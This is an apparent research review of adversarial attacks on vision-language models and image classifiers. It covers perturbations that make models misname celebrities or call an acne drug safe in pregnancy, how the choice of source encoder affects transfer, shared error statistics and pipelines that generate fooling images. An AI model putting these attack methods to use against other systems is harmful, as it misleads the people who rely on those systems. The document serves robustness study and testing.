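A third possibility is that a photograph optimised towards "fake news" contains faint traces of those words, which a VLM that reads text well might pick up. When Zhang and colleagues started from random pixels and optimised towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the resulting image contained a figure like Musk and legible fragments of the words. Such traces would be much weaker at 8/255, and nobody has checked for them in these eight images.

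### Ninety pairs of faces

The face experiment is better evidence because nobody chose the pairings for being easy. The ten people were hand-picked, but the 90 images pair each person with each of the other nine. Each image was also meant to produce a specific wrong name, and noise alone is unlikely to make a model identify Jackie Chan as Shakira. The four models gave the intended name in 145 of 360 answers, or 40%.

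The looser measure is less informative because it counts every answer that fails to name the right person, including answers that name nobody. The study doesn't report how often the models named these people correctly in the original photographs. Ten world-famous faces should be easy to recognize, but some VLMs avoid naming people at all, and such a model would score high on this measure without any perturbation.

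The four models almost never named the chosen person at a budget of 4/255, and they did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. The budget an attack needs also depends on its goal. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues showed six models a photograph of an Apple Watch and one of a cheaper Samsung watch, and all six recommended the Apple Watch. Most switched after a perturbation of only 4/255 pulled the Apple photograph towards a toy watch made of candy. Many different misreadings would make the Apple Watch look worse than the Samsung, but far fewer would make a model name one particular person.

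Most of the gain from extra optimisation steps came in the first 10,000. Going from 15,000 to 20,000 added at most 2 or 3 points for any model. The attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro was strongest at 10,000 steps and then weakened slightly, which looks like the perturbation overfitting to the CLIP encoders. The attack on Llama 4 Maverick kept improving throughout.

Similar faces were easier to swap. Attacks within one gender succeeded more often than attacks across genders, and perturbing a man's photograph towards a woman's worked least often, at 23%. Zhang and colleagues also report 62% success among white celebrities and among South Asian celebrities, but no more than 29% for any combination involving Black celebrities. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. There were only two South Asian celebrities, so their 62% comes from eight answers, two pairings on each of four models. Zhang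 and colleagues acknowledge that pose, lighting and camera angle could also produce the same pattern.

Perturbed images can fool image search as well as chatbots. Given a photograph of Donald Trump perturbed towards Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. This is a single example, but it suggests that a VLM couldn't rely on a web search to correct the error, because the search may make the same mistake.

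### Why the same image fares differently

Nobody outside the companies knows which encoders the closed models use, so testers have to guess which public encoders resemble them. Zhao and colleagues show how much this guess matters. Public encoders differ in the size of the patches they cut images into. The researchers perturbed images on four pairs of encoders, using the same patch size within each pair, and kept the rest of the method fixed. Three pairs were CLIP encoders, and the fourth came from DINOv2, a public family trained on images without captions.

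| Two source encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |

A tester who had used only the first three pairs would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was nearly immune. The pair that worked best on Claude was the worst on the other two models. Perhaps Claude 3.7's encoder also uses large patches, or perhaps the system shrinks images before encoding them, which would remove fine detail but preserve coarse changes. We can't determine which from the success rates alone, but a low rate on a closed model may reflect the choice of source encoders more than the model itself.

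Text in the picture is another reason attacks fail to transfer, because many VLMs read words well and a perturbation that hides an object doesn't necessarily hide a printed word. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph inside a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, and it worked only when they perturbed the whole screenshot, text included. Medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. At that budget, five of the six models took a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnancy supplement and called it safe in all five trials. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and warned against it. It may have read the name on the box, although one picture can't establish that.

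Refusals can be mistaken for robustness. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a screenshot of an article about a drug arrest towards a photograph of Musk and asked the models who the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk every time. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did not name Musk, but they didn't recognise the real subject either. Counting only answers that named Musk would make four of the six models look robust.

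The second article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and gave his name. This time GPT 5.4 and Claude didn't decline, and both named Musk in every attempt, as did Grok, Qwen and Gemini. Only Llama gave the right name. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the drug arrest in the first article triggered the refusals. If so, GPT 5.4 and Claude may have misread the first screenshot too, and their policy of not naming people in some contexts may have hidden the error. The same could be true of the face experiment, which left out these two models.

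The wording of the question also affects which part of the image the model relies on. When asked who the person in the article was, the models went by the face, but when asked what the article said about the person, they read the headline and gave the correct name. Longer answers also reveal more about what the model perceived. When Zhang and colleagues asked Grok an open question about a perturbed box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, it warned of harm to the baby and went on to discuss Roaccutane, the drug the perturbation imitated. When asked for a one-sentence answer, Grok kept the warning but left out the explanation. Asking for a description as well as a verdict therefore helps a tester learn what the model perceived.

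How well a perturbation works when the question changes seems to depend on how researchers made it. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* that existing attacks easily overfit to one prompt and lose their effect on another. But Dong and colleagues found that images that fooled Bard still did so when they reworded the request for a description. They had optimised those images on encoders alone, without a question, so there was no wording to overfit to. They also changed only the phrasing, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed what they asked about.

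### Models released after the May study

The current version of Zhao and colleagues' study also covers models newer than any Zhang and colleagues tested. It again uses a budget of 16/255, on 100 random pairs of photographs.

| Model | Judged a success | At least half the keywords | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 88% | 48% |

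Attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash across the step sizes tried. Adding two more public models as sources, DINOv2 and the small VLM InternVL3-1B, raised the success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. With a smaller budget of 8/255, the rates were 44% to 51% on the three GPT-6 family models tested, compared with 98% on Grok 4.7. At 4/255, the rates on the GPT-6 models were at most 20%.

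Using random pairs addresses the concern that hand-picked photographs might have made the attack in the May study look stronger than it is. There is still no test on the original photographs, but the weakest attack in the comparison, which uses a single encoder, provides a similar check. Its images scored 0% to 3% on all three models in the table, so the judge almost never reports a success when the perturbation has no effect. The same images passed the loosest keyword measure, which requires only a quarter of the keywords, more often, at 13% to 17%.

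The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested. Its own rate is almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, though both models come from OpenAI. There are clearer signs of chance variation. For what appears to be the same configuration, the study reports 60%, 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra in different places, and 58%, 72% and 76% for GPT-6 Luna, the third model of the family. The models answered with some randomness, and companies update the systems behind a model's name. A ten-point gap between two models in these tests therefore means little, but the gap between the GPT-6 models and the rest is too large to dismiss.

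Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. With the same four source encoders, the attack success rate fell from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of either change could come from the switch in judges, since GPT-4o judged the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol the newer ones. But the share of answers containing every keyword moved the same way, halving for OpenAI's models and rising from 11% to 48% for Anthropic's. A company's standing in one test also doesn't carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely model to call the news photographs fake, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was far easier to mislead about the content of a random photograph than either of the OpenAI models tested alongside it.

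## Do different models fail on the same unmodified images?

Different models fail on the same unmodified images far more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. But these images have no unperturbed original to compare against, so a shared error may come from a weakness the models have in common, or from chance, a confusing image, or a wrong label.

### Correcting for chance

If two models each get 20% of images wrong and their errors have nothing to do with each other, both will still be wrong on 4% of the images (0.2 × 0.2). Both will be right on 64%, so they will get the same result on 68% of images by chance alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, remove this chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to a questionnaire. They call the result error consistency. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the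 two models' accuracies, and $c_{obs}$ as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong,

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Kappa is 0 if the models agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. The Jaccard overlap, another common measure, divides the number of images that both models get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. It does not correct for chance.

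| Invented figures, 1,000 images | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Pair D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 40 | 100 | 250 | 10 |
| Exactly one wrong | 320 | 200 | 500 | 180 |
| Both right | 640 | 700 | 250 | 810 |
| Same result | 68% | 80% | 50% | 82% |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Only pair B shares errors beyond chance. Raw agreement is highest for pair D because accurate models often agree by both being right. The Jaccard overlap doesn't distinguish pair B from pair C, whose errors overlap only because its models are wrong half the time.

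Kappa also has limitations. Suppose one model errs on 10% of images and another on 40%, and the second model's errors include all of the first's. Every failure of the better model transfers to the worse one, yet kappa is only 0.29 because the two error rates are so different. Small tests also add noise. With 160 images, the kappa for two unrelated models will fall anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses this problem.

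Kappa also ignores which wrong label each model gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. Two models that err on the same 200 images but never choose the same wrong label would score a perfect 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same, and adjusts $c_{exp}$ for the number of wrong options. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. With ten answer options, pair B would score 0.30 if its models gave the same wrong answer on half of their shared errors, and 0.44 if they always did.

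This correction treats every wrong option as equally likely, which is rarely true of images. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) tested VLMs on fine-grained classification, or telling similar things apart, and found that 100 pairings of a true label with a mistaken one accounted for 45.5% of the errors on new images. Shared runner-up labels therefore inflate this measure too.

Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare sixteen convolutional networks and people on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed closely whatever their design. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and wiring. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but was only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. All sixteen networks were trained on ImageNet,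 so shared data may explain much of their agreement.

### Wrong labels look like shared failures

A model is also marked wrong when it classifies an image correctly but the label is mistaken. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much this matters, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two separate projects have relabelled by hand. Guo tested 66 published classifiers, all trained with ImageNet's labels, and all 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 of the images. A single ResNet-50 was marked wrong on about a quarter of the images. If all 66 classifiers had that error rate and their errors were independent, there would be no image that they all got wrong.

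Most of these shared failures came from the labelling rather than the models' vision. Of the 1,833 images on which the relabellers reached a verdict, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. In the other relabelling, the figure was 69%. A further 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name an object that was present and still be marked wrong. Only 204 images, or 11%, showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model named.

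Wrong labels can produce a high kappa between models that have no weakness in common. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, that neither of two models gives those labels, and that each independently misreads 10% of the other 900. The two models then share 109 errors, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 and a kappa of 0.47. Real models sometimes do give the wrong label. At least one of the 66 classifiers gave it on about four fifths of the mislabelled ImageNet images, probably because the training labels contain similar mistakes.

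### Choosing images because models fail on them

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and others built a test called ImageNet-A from such failures. They collected photographs from the web, kept those that ResNet-50 models misclassified, and had people pick out clear pictures of a single object. The test covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The human check seems to have worked. Guo had one person label a sample without seeing the original labels and found that 10% of the original labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard, a later test, kept images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops tried. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label.

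Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to create the pictures for *ImageNet-D*. The pictures combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. The generator received no feedback from a classifier, unlike in a pipeline that searches for one model's errors. One CLIP model labelled about 94% to 96% of the pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures that all four source models (three CLIP models and an ordinary ResNet-50) misclassified, and people checked that each showed the intended object. That left 4,835 images.

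This selection rule raises the failure rate of any new model, even one that shares no particular weakness with the sources. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, for example, any model misreads each of 9,000 easy images with a probability of 2% and each of 900 hard ones with a probability of 50%, and it always fails on the remaining 100, which have wrong labels. Within each group, the models' errors are independent.

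| Source models that must all fail | Images kept | New model's error rate | Share of kept images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 7% | 1% |
| 1 | 730 | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 329 | 65% | 30% |
| 4 | 156 | 82% | 64% |
| 8 | 104 | 98% | 97% |

The error rate climbs because each extra source model filters out more of the easy images, as with the fragile photographs discussed earlier. When Zhang and colleagues went from one source model to eight, the accuracy of three new models likewise kept falling, but more slowly after the fourth source model. They take this as evidence that the failures transfer, and by their definition the failures do, but shared difficulty alone would produce the same curve.

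They also applied the rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| New model | Accuracy on all of ImageNet | On ImageNet photographs that the source models failed | On ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated images expose shared failures about as well as natural ones. The natural images look slightly harder, but that may be because some are mislabelled. When Guo applied the same four-model rule to ImageNet's validation images, 41.4% of the images it kept were mislabelled. People had checked the generated images, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar check of the natural ones.

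The scores for LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, both VLMs, are not directly comparable with CLIP's because these models chose between only two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that a source CLIP model rated most likely. Guessing would score 50%, which is LLaVa's overall result on ImageNet-D. LLaVa scored 40.5% on images with unusual textures and 36.3% on images with unusual materials, so it chose CLIP's mistake more often than the right answer. Difficulty alone would push a model's score towards 50%, not below it. These results are the best evidence in the study that two models were misled by the same thing.

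MiniGPT-4 got 72% of the ImageNet-D images right, so most of these failures do not extend to every model. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet did worst, at about 7% to 14%, even though three of the four source models were CLIP models. The study doesn't report these classifiers' accuracy on the generated pictures before selection. Part of the problem seems to be that they were not trained on such images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on about 111,000 generated pictures that the source models had classified correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%.

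### Errors that vision-language models share

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, compared errors on images not selected for difficulty. They asked GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku 17,056 multiple-choice questions about photographs. All three are small 2025 models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, though the researchers describe them as frontier models. They asked each question three times and counted a model as wrong only if it failed every time, which removes most of the random errors.

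The Jaccard overlap between any two models' errors was 0.32 to 0.37, meaning that about half of one model's errors were also errors for the other. Hou and colleagues don't report the overlap expected by chance, but their accuracy results on a separate set of 1,145 questions allow a rough estimate. The models got 15.6% to 21.8% of those questions wrong, so unrelated errors would have an overlap of about 0.09 to 0.11. The observed overlap is more than three times as large and corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4.

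A kappa of 0.4 is more substantial than it sounds, because even repeated runs of one model don't agree perfectly. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six VLMs three times each on a path-following test whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. Kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. The task is different, so these figures are only a rough guide for judging the overlap between models.

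Hou and colleagues also sorted the errors into 12 types, such as miscounting, misreading text and misjudging where things are. When two models both failed on a question, their errors were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than the overlap in failures. GPT-5 assigned the types, given the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and the paper reports no human check of its labels. Hou and colleagues also chose the 12 types by hand after reading these same models' errors.

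The figure also lacks a chance baseline. If 60% of errors were of one type, 20% of another and 2% of each of the other ten, two labels drawn at random would match 40% of the time. The question itself often determines the type of error, since a model that fails a question about the number of people in a picture has probably miscounted. Two models can make the same type of error but give different wrong answers.

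To test whether errors are predictable from the input alone, Hou and colleagues trained a small network on the internal numbers and confidence measures that another VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, produced for each image and question. The network never saw the answers of the model whose errors it was predicting. Given one question that the model got wrong and one that it did not, the network rated the first as riskier 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single network for all three models did about as well as separate ones, so most of what it could predict was shared by the models. However, only 25% to 41% of the questions that the separate networks flagged were ones the model got wrong.

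Predicting the type of error was harder. The network's first guess was right 50% to 66% of the time, and one of its first two guesses was right 73% to 78% of the time. Hou and colleagues found that telling a model which type of error GPT-5 had assigned to its wrong answer changed its accuracy by only −2.1 to +2.4 points, while hints written for the particular image raised it by 3.8 to 7.7 points. The hint writer was trained on the original three models, yet its hints corrected 28% to 44% of five other models' errors, compared with 7% to 14% for an instruction to think step by step. This fits the idea that many errors come from the image and question.

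Some of those causes may be faulty answer keys. One published example asks what vehicle a man is riding. GPT-5 Nano took it for a quad bike and answered "bike", but the key is "tractor". After a hint, the model switched to "tractor" and cited the vehicle's handlebars, which are typical of a quad bike, not a tractor. Hou and colleagues present this as a corrected error. Guo's results suggest that such cases are concentrated among shared failures here too. On another set of image questions, the share of disputed answers among the questions that VLMs failed grew much as the share of wrong labels did on ImageNet.

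But models don't share all their errors. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) took 500 images and, for each wrong answer, counted how many models from other groups gave the same wrong answer. Wrong answers shared by at most a quarter of those models were nearly five times as common as those shared by at least three quarters. Models were also more likely to repeat the widely shared answers after the image was altered, doing so 61% of the time in one group of tests, compared with 27% for the rarely shared ones. The comparison doesn't control for the models' confidence or for wrong labels, so the difference may come from either.

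### Do errors grow more alike as models improve?

Different language models seem to fail on the same inputs. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 42% on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about double the chance rate or more. It was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. For a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only one, it was 97%.

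Errors in the answer key could produce part of this trend. In the earlier example, two models that independently missed 10% of the correctly labelled images had a kappa of 0.47. If they missed 30% instead, kappa would be 0.19. As models improve, they make fewer errors of their own while the errors in the key remain, so the models look more alike even if their own errors stay independent. Questions with wrong keys would look very hard, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

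Both studies tested text questions, so they can't establish the trend for images. The older evidence on vision compares models with people, not with one another. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate networks were no more human-like on line drawings or mixed-texture pictures. On *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from distorted images, kappa between newer vision models and people is still only 0.15 to 0.45. A direct test could use Guo's 103 classifiers and twice-relabelled images, comparing pairs of classifiers at each level of accuracy and counting only images whose labels were accepted in both relabellings.

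## How do automated pipelines generate images that fool a model, and do those images fool others?

Pipelines that look for failures in classifiers search over images, while those for VLMs can also search over questions. A classifier pipeline runs generated images through the model under test and keeps the ones it misclassifies. The ImageNet-D pipeline filters a set of images generated in advance, but most pipelines use the model's errors to decide which images to generate next. Other classifiers also misclassify between about a third and nine tenths of the images found this way, though some of those images may be mislabeled.

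### Generating pictures from captions

An early design comes from Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. It connects three existing models and needs no access to the classifier's weights:

1. Imagen, a text-to-image generator, draws many pictures of a known class from a short prompt, such as one asking for a realistic photograph of a fly. The prompt supplies the correct label.
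2. The classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, labels the pictures. A picture counts as a failure only if the classifier's three likeliest labels include neither the true class nor a close relative of it.
3. The pipeline groups the failures by wrong label and by how similar their representations are.
4. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the pictures in each group, and the pipeline combines the sentences that fit the whole group best.
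5. Imagen draws new pictures from that description. If the classifier fails on them more often than on pictures from the plain prompt, the description is a candidate explanation, and the pipeline tries to shorten it.

With the plain prompt, ResNet-50 classified a fly as a bee in 0.0014% of pictures. Adding that the fly was on a flower raised this to 0.72%, about 500 times the original rate. The model classified crayfish in a net as chain-link fences in 1.73% of pictures, up from 0.00047%. Measuring rates this low takes many pictures, and one of the baseline figures required 9.1 million.

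Giving the same description to a different generator tests whether the failure is specific to Imagen. Wiles and colleagues used DALL·E 2 to generate 30 images from each prompt. Adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled as bees from none to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled as fences from none to four. With 30 photographs from Google Image Search for each description, the number rose from none to two for flies and from none to four for crayfish.

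A wider check on photographs used five ResNet-50 networks and up to 100 photographs for each of 36 more descriptions. The mistake appeared for only six descriptions. For example, the networks mistook flying robins for hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. For the other 30, the mistake never occurred, with or without the added description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs, but this can't be the whole reason. ResNet-50 mistook white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls in 75% of Imagen's pictures, and a rate anywhere near that would show up in 100 photographs. Either the search returned few such envelopes, or the failure depends on how Imagen draws them.

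The flower also makes other classifiers mistake flies for bees, but much more rarely. The rate was 0.023% for one vision transformer and 0.003% for a more accurate one, roughly 30 and 270 times lower than ResNet-50's.

To test individual images, Wiles and colleagues captioned the photographs in ImageNet-A, generated up to a thousand images from each caption and kept some of the images that a given classifier misclassified. This gave 12,332 failures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer. A second ResNet-50, trained with a different random seed, failed on 78% of the ResNet-50 set, and a second vision transformer failed on 77% of the transformer set. Three classifiers pretrained on a larger image collection failed on 39% to 53% of the ResNet-50 set and 50% to 61% of the transformer set. Errors were most alike within a family. On both sets together, kappa was 0.62 between two of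 the transformers pretrained on more data, but 0.20 between one of them and an early Inception network.

These are transfer rates in the strict sense, because every picture had fooled its source model. There is no perturbation baseline, but finding one failure took hundreds to thousands of pictures, so a classifier's ordinary error rate on such pictures must be around 1% or lower, far below even the 39% transfer rate.

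### Searching over prompts

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched directly for words that cause misclassification instead of using captions. Their prompt is a fixed sentence about an animal, with blanks for the number of animals, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. A genetic algorithm, which imitates selection and breeding, fills the blanks over eight rounds. It starts with 20 random prompts, and the image generator Midjourney draws several pictures from each. A prompt's score is the share of its pictures that the classifier misreads, plus a small bonus if CLIP finds them similar to a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". High-scoring prompts are more likely to become parents, and each child takes each word from one of its two parents, with occasional random changes. The algorithm also deletes two words of the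 worst prompt from the vocabulary.

The resulting pictures fooled ResNet-101 84.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for pictures from prompts with randomly filled blanks and 4.1% for pictures from plain prompts. Successful prompts often included "green", "foggy", "stretching" and "wearing clothes". Zhu and colleagues also searched Google for photographs matching such descriptions, and ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of 50 photographs, compared with 14% for random descriptions.

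They then took 100 pictures found with each of three source classifiers and tested them on twelve classifiers. The table shows the attack success rates for six of the twelve.

| Source | ResNet | ViT | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L | Inception-v3 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97% | 91% | 91% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| ViT | 84% | 95% | 88% | 92% | 99% | 96% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 79% | 88% | 77% | 80% | 84% | 72% |

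Zhu and colleagues describe ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L as adversarially trained, but neither resisted these pictures. In the bottom row, pictures found with ConvNeXt-L fooled it 77% of the time, yet they fooled nine of the eleven other classifiers more often. The search seems to have found pictures that every classifier struggles with, rather than a weakness specific to ConvNeXt-L.

The study has no perturbation baseline, and for animal pictures it reports random-prompt results only for ResNet-101. Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned classifiers to tell ten animals apart, and a classifier guessing among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time. They probably used those versions here, in which case many of the classifiers did no better than guessing.

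### Steering a generator towards a second class

Diffusion models make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steers those steps to produce, for example, a picture of a tiger that the source classifier labels "toilet paper". At each of 200 steps, Stable Diffusion computes one direction towards a picture of a tiger and another towards a picture containing both a tiger and toilet paper, and the method mixes them with a weight of 0.2 on the second. Once the picture has begun to take shape, the method also estimates the finished picture, transforms several copies of that estimate, and uses the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards "toilet paper". If the classifier still gives another label at the end, the method tries again with stronger steering.

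Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images per run and tested them on nine classifiers, two of them adversarially trained. They ran the method with a random wrong class and with the wrong class whose name CLIP rates as most similar to the true one. Their published averages include the source model, so the table gives the mean success rate on the other eight classifiers.

| Source | Unaltered photographs | PGD | AutoAttack | Steered to a random class | Steered to a similar class |
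|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.7% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 49.8% | 63.4% |
| ViT-H | 5.0% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

PGD, a plain iterative perturbation attack, raises the models' error rate by less than two points over their baseline. The steered images raise it far more, but two features of the comparison exaggerate the gap.

The perturbation attacks are the kind that transfers worst. A test against OPS, the strongest method in the 2026 benchmark, might have reversed the order.

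The first column also measures errors on photographs, whereas Stable Diffusion generated the steered pictures from scratch. An older steering method, which uses the same generator but steers with only the classifier's gradient, fooled the other eight models on 31% to 34% of pictures, whichever source it used. Collins and colleagues say its pictures differ from unsteered ones by at most a small perturbation. Small perturbations barely transferred in their test, so the classifiers would probably have misclassified about a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures without steering. If so, steering ResNet-50's pictures towards a random class fooled the other models on about 30% of the pictures they would otherwise have classified correctly, not 52%.

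### Editing photographs by trial and error

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, start from a real photograph and never use a gradient. They need only the confidence scores that the classifier returns:

1. Gemma, a model that reads images and text, looks at the photograph, its label and the record of earlier attempts. It proposes one change of background, one of weather and one of material or colour.
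2. FLUX.2, an image editor that follows written instructions, makes the three edited photographs.
3. The classifier scores each one. The score is the confidence in the likeliest wrong label minus the confidence in the correct one, so a positive score is an error.
4. If there is an error, Gemma compares the edited photograph with the original and accepts or rejects it. A rejection goes into the record with a short reason.
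5. Otherwise the pipeline combines the edits, keeping a combination only if it raises the score, and begins another round. It stops after 100 queries.

The method fooled each classifier it searched against on 78% to 98% of photographs, using an average of 6 to 14 queries per success. Song and colleagues then took the images found on three of the models, a transformer (Swin), a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a state-space model (ViM), and tested each set on ten other models.

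| Source | Source itself | ResNet-50 | ViT | MambaVision (part state-space) | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | Mean of ten other models | Same mean, MCGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 89.3% | 56.1% | 51.9% | 36.7% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 59.3% | 53.1% | 40.5% | 63.3% | 53.8% | 20.9% |
| ViM | 90.9% | 53.7% | 48.7% | 30.9% | 61.6% | 48.9% | 20.1% |

MCGAttack transferred best of the four query-based perturbation methods in the comparison. It is a weak baseline because it fooled Swin on only 23.8% of photographs, which left few failures to transfer. Its mean rate on the other ten models is 87% of its rate on Swin, while the mean rate for the edited photographs is only 59% of their rate on Swin. These ratios are crude because both counts include errors unrelated to the source model, but they don't support the idea that an edit that fools one model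 is more likely than a perturbation to fool another.

Each target's failure rate also hardly depends on the source. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 failed on 62% to 63% of the edited photographs in all three rows, which suggests that much of the transfer comes from the target's general difficulty with edited photographs. Ordinary errors explain little of the transfer, since photographs altered by the weakest perturbation method produced error rates of only 0.7% to 12.4% on the other models.

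Song and colleagues also applied the written instructions to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. With instructions found on Swin, Swin failed on 36.7% of the photographs and ResNet-50 on 49.5%. With instructions found on ConvNeXt, the rates were 36.9% and 50.1%, so the source model again made almost no difference. These rates probably include ordinary errors, since a typical ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's validation photographs.

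### Why changes of content carry over better than pixel noise

Changes to an image's content can exploit coincidences in the training data that models share. Wiles and colleagues examined a generated image of a mushroom, held in a hand above grass, that a vision transformer classified as a snail. The ten ImageNet training pictures with the closest representations were all of snails, and they shared features with the image, such as a hand or grass. The closest pictures of mushrooms did not. Any network trained on ImageNet could learn to connect hands and grass with snails, whatever its design. This is the fragile-pattern explanation again, except that people can see the pattern and a small change doesn't destroy it.

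A search over words also has few candidates to try, so it is unlikely to overfit to the peculiarities of one network. If each of the seven blanks in Zhu and colleagues' sentence had eight options, as the weather blank does, there would be about two million prompts, far fewer than the versions of one photograph that a perturbation budget allows, though the generator's randomness adds some variety to the images.

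Collins and colleagues have direct evidence that removing pixel-level detail helps images fool other models. When they stopped transforming the copies before computing the gradient, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose slightly, from 96.9% to 98.7%, but the mean rate on the other eight models fell from 51.8% to 42.4%. Random resizing serves the same purpose in ordinary perturbation attacks.

The other difference is that a new background can change a picture much more than a perturbation budget allows. Song and colleagues used DINOv2 to measure how similar the altered photographs were to the originals, with 1 meaning identical.

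| Method, with Swin as source | What it changes | Similarity | Mean success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | Pixels | 0.98 | 4.8% |
| NCF | Colours | 0.96 | 31.5% |
| MCGAttack | Pixels | 0.94 | 20.7% |
| Song and colleagues' method | Background, weather, material | 0.78 | 52.6% |
| DiffAttack | A diffusion model's code for the photograph | 0.75 | 55.3% |
| ACA | Content, through a diffusion model | 0.53 | 60.3% |

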